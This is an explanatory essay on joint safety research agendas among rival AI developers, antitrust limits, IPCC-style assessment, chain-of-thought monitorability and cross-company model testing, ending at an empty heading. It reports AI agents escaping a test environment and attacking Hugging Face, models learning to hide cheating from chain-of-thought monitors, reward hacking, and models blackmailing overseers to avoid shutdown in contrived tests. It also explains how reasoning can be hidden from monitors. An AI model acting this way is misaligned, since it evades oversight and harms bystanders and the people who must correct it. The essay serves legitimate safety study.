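# Joint AI safety research agendas among competing developers, and whether an IPCC-style assessment body for AI could work

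## What a joint research agenda is, and what a scientific assessment is

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they compete for customers, engineers and computing power. None of them, nor anyone else, yet knows how to guarantee that very capable AI systems will work as intended and resist misuse. Work on this shared problem is called AI safety research, and researchers at rival developers sometimes publish plans for it together.

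Governments, meanwhile, have set up expert bodies to tell them what scientists know about AI. Politicians and researchers often call such a body an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Joint research agendas and scientific assessments have different purposes and can fail for different reasons, but they are easy to confuse because both produce long documents with many expert authors.

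### Agendas, statements, standards and assessments

A joint research agenda is a publication in which people from several organisations set out which research problems deserve work and why. In July 2025, for example, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations urged more work on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from a model's written reasoning what the model is doing or intends to do. An agenda is not binding, so it fails if other researchers agree with it but do not change what they work on.

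A joint statement records what its signatories believe or promise. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter whose signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Such a statement does not specify an experiment for researchers to run. Its effect depends on who signed it and whether the people it addresses, in this case US officials, act on it. If the signatories promise something themselves, its effect also depends on whether they keep their word.

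A standards body writes common rules or test methods, and may check whether developers follow them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standard works only if developers follow it, and writing one does not make them do so. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats setting standards, helping developers apply them and monitoring compliance as separate functions. At the time, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC had begun work on AI standards, but the paper found little implementation support, oversight or certification.

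A scientific assessment is a structured review, written by appointed experts for decision-makers, of what existing research shows. The experts do no new research. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI that began after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. An assessment needs to be credible to people who did not write it. A minister has no time to check several hundred papers and may dislike the conclusion, so she must trust that the experts reported the research fairly.

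Ho and colleagues expected each kind of institution to face different obstacles. A commission that builds scientific consensus would have to cope with politicisation and limited existing research. An organisation that sets standards would have to persuade states to take part and then keep up with a fast-changing technology. A joint research project might not get access to the models it wanted to study, and might draw safety researchers away from the developers where they were more useful.

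Microsoft reached a similar view after a workshop with experts on aviation, nuclear, climate, physics and financial institutions. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), president Brad Smith and chief responsible AI officer Natasha Crampton wrote that asking which functions AI governance needs was more useful than asking which institution to copy. Yet the foreword blurs research and assessment when it groups the IPCC with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as institutions that facilitate scientific research across borders, even though only CERN runs experiments. A page later, it correctly describes the IPCC's role as driving scientific consensus.

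Confusing these jobs matters because success at one is poor evidence of success at the others. If rival researchers agree on what to study, it doesn't follow that their employers would accept the same rules. A panel could summarise the science faultlessly without requiring any company to change its conduct.

### Why competitors would cooperate on safety

One reason for competitors to share a research agenda is cost. Once someone publishes a safety method, every developer can use it, including those that paid nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better way of detecting deception in models costs 10 to develop and is worth 6 to each of three companies. No company would develop it alone, but if they split the bill, each pays about 3.3 and comes out ahead. Each would do better still if the other two paid 5 apiece, and if all three wait for the others to pay, nobody develops the method.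 A shared agenda lowers the cost a little by sparing companies duplicate work, but it does not remove the temptation to wait.

Speed creates a separate and harder problem, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. If one company cuts its spending on safety and testing to release sooner, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, so the rivals cut their spending too. The companies finish in roughly the order they would have anyway, but all of them have built riskier systems. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to gain by defecting. Here, a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and it can still compete over everything else.

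Askell and colleagues named five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- the companies trust one another;
- they all gain a good deal if everyone cooperates;
- a company that cooperates alone loses little;
- a company that defects alone gains little;
- they all lose heavily if everyone defects.

Joint safety research does well on the third condition. A company that publishes a safety method and gets nothing in return has lost some researchers' time, while a company that holds back a model when its rivals do not may lose a market. Sharing research is therefore easier than agreeing to hold back models. The paper recommends shared research partly as a way to make other cooperation more likely. That is plausible, but a record of joint papers does not show that harder forms of cooperation will follow.

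The last condition, shared loss, looked more abstract in 2019 than it does now. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. Within two months the accident had become a political problem for every developer, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was citing it as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

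Not everyone accepts that developers need each other for this. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that they already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. Askell and colleagues grant that market pressure, liability law and regulation keep most industries tolerably safe. They doubt that these forces are strong enough in AI, because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm falls on people who bought nothing. Zuckerberg's argument applies to faults that customers notice, but it applies poorly to the Hugging Face attack, where the victim was a bystander to somebody else's test rather than a dissatisfied customer.

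### What holds them back

A company that enters a market early can lock in users who find it troublesome to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and talent before its rivals do. The size of this advantage in AI is uncertain. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers in many industries have done better than pioneers by copying their research and learning from their mistakes. They present their own argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic case. If the advantage turned out to be small, companies would face much less pressure to skimp on safety.

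Trade secrets limit what companies will show each other. A detailed account of why a model misbehaved may also reveal how its developer trained it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists this as a possible shortcoming of the exercise. Another commercial worry is that a company that helps set the safety threshold for release gains some influence over when a competitor's product reaches the market, as the newsletter aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*.

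In US competition (antitrust) law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, meaning that they don't weigh the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", comparing the benefits to competition with the harms.

Felstead, a lawyer, works through what this would mean for a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work on similar models after one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on what the companies promise one another:

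| Form of pause | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|
| Each company pauses of its own accord | Little risk, since there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk; a court may see a restriction of output and condemn it *per se* |
| Each company signs with the same outside auditor and pauses when any developer's model fails | Still possibly a restriction of output, but independent and objective tests would help the case for the rule of reason |
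| A law requires the pause | No violation |

A published list of research problems restricts nobody's output, so a research agenda should carry little of the risk described in that table. Enforcers have said much the same about safety work in general. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, holds that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him alongside current officials who have made similar remarks. A 2014 policy statement by the US agencies also gave companies some reassurance about sharing technical information on cyber threats, but it does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

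The companies disagree about that gap. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported.

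Felstead thinks fear of the law deters companies even from doing things the law permits. The US agencies did not help when they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. The fear has some basis. Clubic recalls a European case in which carmakers were doing joint research on technology to reduce emissions and used it to agree not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

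### Researchers who sign and companies that commit

A paper with OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees among its authors does not necessarily state the companies' positions. The paper by Ho and colleagues has eleven authors, including staff of both companies and academics from several universities, and its proposals oblige neither company to do anything. Sometimes the same person acts both for a company and as an individual. Crampton signed the foreword to *Global Governance* as an officer of Microsoft while she served on a United Nations advisory body on AI "in her personal capacity", so Microsoft is responsible for the foreword but not for what she said at the United Nations.

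A company makes a commitment when it promises, in its own name, something that outsiders can later check. On 3 December 2026, six companies that had signed an AI accord with the White House (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies only "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that second deadline.

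A company's public commitment can still be too vague to check. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead observes that the charter does not explain which projects would qualify or what "close" means, so nobody could say with confidence that OpenAI had broken the commitment.

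Some documents mix personal beliefs with company commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on his own website, Amodei writes in the first person about what he has come to believe. Alongside the essay, he announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which only the company can grant. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces the post announcing this.

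Researchers' personal signatures may be enough for a research agenda, and signing as individuals leaves them freer to depart from their employers' positions. But personal signatures alone cannot give outsiders access to a company's models or files.

### The IPCC, and where the two subjects meet

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Governments use it to commission and approve assessments of climate research. Its authors are experts who review existing work and do no new research for the panel. Government delegates approve each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line.

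Ho and colleagues named the IPCC among the precedents for their proposed Commission on Frontier AI. Two bodies now attempt something comparable: the International AI Safety Report and a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Neither can assess what nobody has measured or disclosed, and AI companies hold much of the evidence, such as unreleased models, internal test results and incident records. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the July 2026 incident ran an internal OpenAI research model, which no scientist could have tested beforehand without OpenAI's permission.

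Cooperation among developers affects how well an assessment can work. A panel can review and compare results if researchers at rival companies agree to measure the same property of their models and publish what they find. When their employers keep the results private, the panel has to rely on what outsiders can learn from the models on sale.

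## Research agendas written by people from competing developers

Researchers at competing companies have written agendas together since at least 2016. The early ones proposed problems for other researchers to study. A 2025 paper recommended that the companies change how they test and build models, and in September 2026 scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write advice for heads of government. A company may lose much more by giving up a more efficient model than a doctoral student does by taking up an interesting problem.

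### Problems to study and dangers to test for

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted machine-learning researchers to see accidents as something they could study with the methods they already used. By an accident they meant harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked at Google at the time, and one of his co-authors worked at OpenAI. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

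- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check each decision.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
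- Distributional shift: it moves from the office to a factory floor, where its old habits are dangerous.

Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designers gave the robot the wrong objective. Oversight is hard when the designers know what they want but can't practically check often whether the robot is doing it. Exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even with a sound objective, because the robot has too little experience, or experience from a different environment than the one it works in.

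"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments for each problem. To study side effects, for example, a researcher could simulate a room where a program must move a block past some vases, and see whether it learns to avoid breaking them without being told to. Anyone with a computer could begin this kind of work without a company's permission. Researchers still use much of the paper's vocabulary, and reward hacking has become a routine concern in training.

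*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed two kinds of test that depended more on the companies. The tests were meant to address harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could, for example, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, help somebody acquire weapons or copy itself to other computers. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use such abilities harmfully when nobody has asked it to.

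Both tests are necessary because harm can start with a person or with the model. A well-behaved model with dangerous abilities may still be a danger if a criminal can get around its safeguards. The paper therefore recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was itself misaligned. Test results would inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, what to tell outsiders, and how tightly to guard it. The paper acknowledged that tests would miss some dangers, including any that nobody had thought of, and that a good result might make people too confident.

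Within a year of the paper's publication, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety policy that relied on tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper was not the only reason, since OpenAI had already let an outside group test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources before releasing the model in March 2023. But the paper gave companies and governments a shared description of what to test for while the companies were deciding what their policies should contain.

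### What rivals can safely share

Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, wrote up the results of a conference held that April, with participants from companies, universities and governments. They sorted safety research into three areas:

- Assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a system's harms are.
- Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it to do that, and verify the result.
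- Control covers ways to monitor a system after release and to intervene when it misbehaves.

The areas form successive layers of defence, so control might catch a fault that developers failed to prevent and assessors missed. They also cover most of what safety researchers were already doing, which probably made agreement easier but does little to help a funder decide what to drop.

The authors' more original argument is that rivals lose little by sharing some safety advances, because these give their inventor little commercial advantage and serve everyone's interest. Boeing and Airbus compete for the same airlines but still exchange safety information, because a crash damages trust in flying generally. Likewise, no AI company or country gains when a system causes an accident or helps a terrorist. The authors suggest that risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods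 are suitable for sharing.

This is convincing for much of assessment. A company that learns how to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons has not made its product better. It is less convincing for development, where the methods that make a model safer often make it more useful too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train systems on human preferences, partly as safety research, and it later became central to commercial chatbots. A company that expected the next such method to be worth billions would think harder before publishing it. The comparison with aviation also leaves out the regulators and crash investigators who can compel a manufacturer to disclose what it knows, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose.

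### Why some reasoning has to appear in text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) focused on one property of current models, that their reasoning can be monitored, and warned that developers might unintentionally destroy it. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. A separate automated monitor can read those steps and flag a harmful plan, so that the developer can block the action or investigate. Such plans are sometimes easy to spot. For example, models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack".

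The paper's main argument for why this works is based on the structure of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. To produce each word or piece of a word, a Transformer passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers. It can only get a result from the top back to the bottom by writing it as text, which it then reads as input. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can perform one step of a calculation, and a problem needs 1,000 steps in sequence. The model must write down intermediate results at least nine times to finish, much as a person doing long division writes down remainders.

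That argument would still hold if the notes weren't in plain English, and in principle a model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect the notes to stay readable because models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing and tend to use language as people do. Unlike the earlier argument, which rests on the architecture, this one relies on a habit that further training could change.

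On easier tasks a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, though it may do so anyway. A monitor can catch misbehaviour that appears in this text, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model behaved well. The authors acknowledge that nobody knows how many of the successes so far came from tasks where the model needed to write out its reasoning, and how many from tasks where it did so only out of habit. They think the worst harms probably require long reasoning, but this isn't established. An AI system trying to copy itself out of a company's computers unnoticed would presumably have to plan, but one that already had authority over something important might do great damage with a single short command.

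Four kinds of development could make chains of thought less useful to a monitor:

- More reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results however it reached them. With enough of it, the text may drift away from readable language, since people neither write nor rate most of it.
- Direct training on the chain of thought. A developer might reward reasoning that is short, tidy or inoffensive, and the model may learn to write whatever earns the reward.
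- Indirect pressure. The same network often generates both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can change the reasoning as well. If developers use a monitor to find and repair flaws in training, over many runs they may also favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.
- New architectures that pass internal states from one step to the next, so that a model can reason at length without writing.

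In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever an automated monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model learned to cheat without writing down its intention. The paper advises developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), and take the results into account when deciding what to train and release. They left those decisions open. A developer whose model became harder to monitor might go back to an earlier version, or accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large improvement in the model's behaviour. A developer considering an architecture without a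 readable chain of thought might weigh whether to proceed and then record its decision in the system card.

The authors didn't propose a firm rule against training the reasoning directly, because doing so might turn out to make models much safer. They also warned that chain-of-thought monitoring may stop working on more advanced models, which might hide their reasoning deliberately or do more of it internally, so they recommended it only as an addition to other safety research. They didn't recommend showing the chain of thought to users, because embarrassing passages might tempt companies to train it to look respectable. These concessions are sensible, but a company could do everything they recommended and still release a model that nobody can monitor.

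### What developers disclosed, and what OpenAI released

A year later, Davies and Guest (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked how much Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed publicly. They presented the audit at a July workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Davies and Bearman (2026) published an update under the same title in November. The four indicators below appear in both versions, and the proposed measures come from the update.

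| Indicator | Question | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Is the reasoning in readable human language? | A score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation that produced the answer? | Results from a set of different tests |
| Detection | Does the monitor catch dangerous behaviour? | The share of harmful actions that get past it |
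| Uplift | How much does reading the reasoning help? | The monitor's performance with the reasoning and without it |

Checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful takes several tests, because the text can mislead readers in different ways. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Researchers can look for this by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In other cases, the model needs the extra steps that writing gives it, but the words do not describe the calculation. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether performance falls, as it should if the model relies on what the text says. A model might also hide information in its choice of words, which researchers can test by paraphrasing the reasoning. If the model does worse when only the wording has changed, the original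 wording carried information that a human reader would miss.

In July no company reported all the indicators, although each had appeared in some form from at least one company. Davies and Guest also asked the companies to give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought, since otherwise nobody can reproduce the companies' figures. In the November version Davies and Bearman made this access a fifth indicator and added information about the model's architecture. By then all three companies had earned a full mark for uplift and a partial mark for everything else.

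Even companies with full marks for uplift aren't comparable, because they use different tasks, conditions and metrics. The marks reflect what a company has published rather than how well its models scored, and most of the underlying results come from the companies' own private tests. Outsiders also usually can't tell whether a developer let automated graders see the chain of thought during training, and companies guard the details of their training closely. Davies and Bearman therefore chose indicators that mostly reveal damage after it has happened.

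That damage became visible between the two versions of the audit. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card that reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as Davies and Bearman quote it. The model could complete many more tasks than its predecessors without any chain of thought, and it was substantially better at controlling what it wrote when it used one. A model would need that control to hide its reasoning from a monitor, though having it doesn't mean that the model hides anything.

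Press reports attributed part of the change to a "looped transformer", which runs information through the same layers several times before it writes anything. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. If the reports are right, far fewer problems force the model to put its reasoning into text. In the invented example above, a 100-layer stack that runs four times can carry out 400 steps in a row without writing. This is very close to the architectural risk that Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described in 2025.

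OpenAI released the model anyway. It followed the paper's advice to measure monitorability and publish the result, and the paper had left the release decision to the developer. So it is hard to say that OpenAI broke with the agenda its employees had signed, even though they had warned about this outcome.

Google DeepMind also described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it found the chain of thought still legible and free of spontaneous attempts at concealment. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. This loss of monitorability matters in practice. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, had it been running. That is good evidence for the method, but it only helps if developers run the monitor.

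The paper did better at producing research, and many of the people who signed it went on to do the work it described. Pachocki and his OpenAI co-author Bowen Baker helped write a study of how to measure monitorability, which OpenAI now builds on in its system cards. In 2026 OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to report uplift in a standard release. At Google DeepMind, two other signatories helped develop a measure for the worry about architectures. The measure, called opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps. Researchers outside the companies have since proposed that developers report it with independent verification. This is the kind of work one would hope to see from a successful agenda, though some of it would have happened without a joint paper, since OpenAI's experiments on monitoring came first.

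### From research to advice for governments

Pachocki also helped write the most ambitious of these papers, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 28 September 2026. Its other authors include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. All the authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

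They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, and years of progress take months or less. They concentrate on software because a better program can be used immediately in the research that produced it, while a better chip must first be manufactured. According to Anthropic figures they cite, AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

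Fully automating research would enlarge the research workforce enormously. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and in one benchmark models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. This estimate has a stated margin of error of a factor of ten in either direction, and assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models.

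A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. The paper compares these two effects with a simple model. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, and suppose that after full automation the amount of research labour grows in proportion to *A*. Let λ measure how much extra labour speeds up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β. The outcome depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next come sooner. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

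The researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Averaging their figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

The evidence for the five-week figure is thin. The 90 per cent credible intervals for *r* include values below 1 in two of the three subfields, and one of them extends down to 0.38. The data come from years in which companies were rapidly buying more computing power, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Chan and colleagues cite one analysis in which an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments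 need to grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they do. They state all of these problems and conclude that a route to an explosion is coherent and consistent with the evidence, but that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one.

They are more worried about the consequences. Dangerous abilities might arrive faster than society could prepare for them. For instance, AI could design a virus quickly, but people would still have to manufacture vaccines and administer them one by one. Humans might understand too little of the research to notice that a system was sabotaging its successors. A company or state with a small lead might also quickly gain a decisive one, leaving nobody able to restrain it.

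The authors give policymakers three priorities:

1. Obtain visibility into how far companies have automated AI research. Governments could require reports on the share of research that AI systems do, how companies divide their spending, and incidents inside the company. They could also place auditors within companies.
2. Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. These might include safety conditions for continuing development, limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, the means to pause particular work in data centres, and tools to verify international agreements.
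3. Prepare society to adapt, with emergency plans, legal limits on how governments use AI, and better medical defences against AI-enabled biological threats.

The first priority still looks partly like a research agenda, since it would supply the data to estimate *r* properly. The second asks governments to use their power over companies. A researcher who studies reward hacking and finds that the problem is minor has lost a year or two, but a government that caps the growth of AI because of a mistaken forecast may delay medical treatments as well as dangers. The authors acknowledge the downside of delay, and warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

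Nobody appointed the paper's authors, and no procedure obliged them to include researchers who disagreed, so their advice to governments needs evidence of wider support. In interviews with 25 researchers, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D* (2026) found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. The interviewees were divided over fixed red lines, but almost all favoured transparency. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also wants more visibility, because evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The paper's first priority therefore has support well beyond its authors, but the interviews provide much less support for the second.

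The paper's message also became stronger in a summary and a news report. The paper proposes that policymakers "consider" limits on how fast capabilities may increase. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the institute where Chan works, addresses heads of government and lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among its examples. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first reported the authors as saying that self-improving AI "will" create an explosion, and only later that they thought it far from certain. A minister who reads either account may come away more confident than the paper's calculations justify.

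### What a joint paper can change

Joint papers seem to work best when readers can act on them independently and with little effort. The safety researchers who signed the monitorability paper could start designing tests on their own, and their companies could add a few results to system cards they were already publishing. A paper with authors from several rival companies also makes it harder for those companies to claim later that they did not know of a danger, and it gives employees a text to cite in arguments with their managers.

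Davies and Bearman see a collective action problem in keeping models monitorable when less readable designs perform better, since each developer may hesitate to give up performance unless its competitors do too. A company can learn from a joint paper that its rivals' researchers share its worry, but the paper gives no assurance about what the rivals will build. Davies and Bearman hoped that public disclosure would provide some assurance by making it embarrassing to let monitorability decline. OpenAI faced criticism over Astra, including from a US senator, but kept the model on the market.

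One release isn't enough to show what effect joint papers have in general. Perhaps without the 2025 paper, OpenAI would have disclosed less about Astra, or another company would have adopted a less readable design sooner. But as far as the public record shows, none of these five papers has stopped a company from releasing a model. To prevent a release, the companies would have to make commitments to each other and let someone verify them, or a government would have to impose requirements.

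The intelligence-explosion paper is too recent to judge by its effect on governments. The clearest test is its most modest request, which is to close a gap in reporting laws. Chan and colleagues point out that existing laws either do not adequately cover the AI systems that companies use internally for research, or do not specify what companies must report about them. If a legislature closes that gap, the paper will have had an effect that research agendas have not.

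## Cooperation between the companies themselves

Companies can take safety measures that their researchers cannot promise in a joint paper, such as opening their models to a rival's testers, passing on a confidential warning about an attack, paying for outside research or holding back a product. They also take on more legal risk than scientists who only give their opinion that everyone should slow down, because two companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. By December 2026, the companies had gone furthest in exchanging information and tests, where they give up little by cooperating, and had accepted few rules that anyone else could enforce.

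### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit that supports safety research, identifies good practices for developing powerful models, and shares what it learns with governments and academics. It doesn't license models or punish members that ignore its advice.

Three months after the launch, the founders and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The fund pays independent researchers, mainly to find better ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The fund partly solves the problem of developers waiting for one another to pay, since all four founders contributed and all can use the results. But the sum was small for companies of this size. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that training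 GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

Most of the Forum's publications are guidance. In 2024 it published early best practices for safety tests, and in 2025 a series of technical reports on company safety policies, covering how to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, measure a model's capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. A new developer could learn a good deal from them about how the leading companies work, but they would give a customer little help in judging which member follows the advice best, because the Forum doesn't rank its members.

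Its most practical achievement is probably a March 2025 agreement in which all the member companies committed to sharing three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as wording that gets past a model's safeguards. The second is threats, such as attempts to break into their systems. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

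Such warnings are useful because developers train their models in similar ways, so a trick that works on one model often works on others. If one company sees a user extract dangerous instructions, it can warn its rivals in time for them to block the same trick the next day, and it loses almost nothing by doing so. The companies keep these warnings confidential because publishing them would help attackers, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged or whether they prevented anything.

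### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards, the filters outside the model that block dangerous requests or answers, for the other's testers. This lets testers see more of the model's own behaviour, including answers that an ordinary customer might not have received. Tests with every filter on show how safe the whole product is, but may not show how the model itself would have responded.

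OpenAI's tests covered four kinds of behaviour:

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Whether the model puts its developer's instructions above a user's | Well, and slightly better than o3 at keeping those instructions secret |
| Whether a user can trick the model into breaking its rules | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Whether the model invents facts when it cannot search the web | They declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more errors |
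| Whether the model deceives people or cheats to reach a goal | Mixed; Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall |

The 70 per cent figure is not clearly good or bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model declines 70 questions out of 100 and gets 15 of the rest wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 50 wrong. The first model gives far fewer wrong answers, but it also gives only 15 correct ones, compared with 40 from the second. A doctor would probably prefer the first model, while somebody preparing for a pub quiz would probably prefer the second.

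Anthropic had a Claude model test each model in many simulated situations and another model grade the transcripts. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, helping simulated users plan terrorist attacks and develop biological weapons with little resistance. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or a tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear. In contrived scenarios, all the models from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail the person in charge of them to avoid being shut down.

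Neither company presented these results as a ranking. OpenAI warned that fair comparison was difficult because each side knew its own models much better than its rival's, and it found mistakes in its automated grading of the attempts to trick models. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial, and its testers could not read the private reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. Because the investigator was a Claude model, the tests may also have probed some weaknesses more thoroughly than others.

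Even so, the exercise gave outsiders a rare published account of a competitor's faults alongside the company's own. Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is more believable because Anthropic had a commercial reason to reach the opposite one. A rival's testers also have different habits and may look where the developer didn't think to. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to decide whether to release a product that its competitor had just criticised. Exchanging unreleased models would be a harder test of cooperation and would require each company to reveal much more to the other.

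### From a letter to a standards authority

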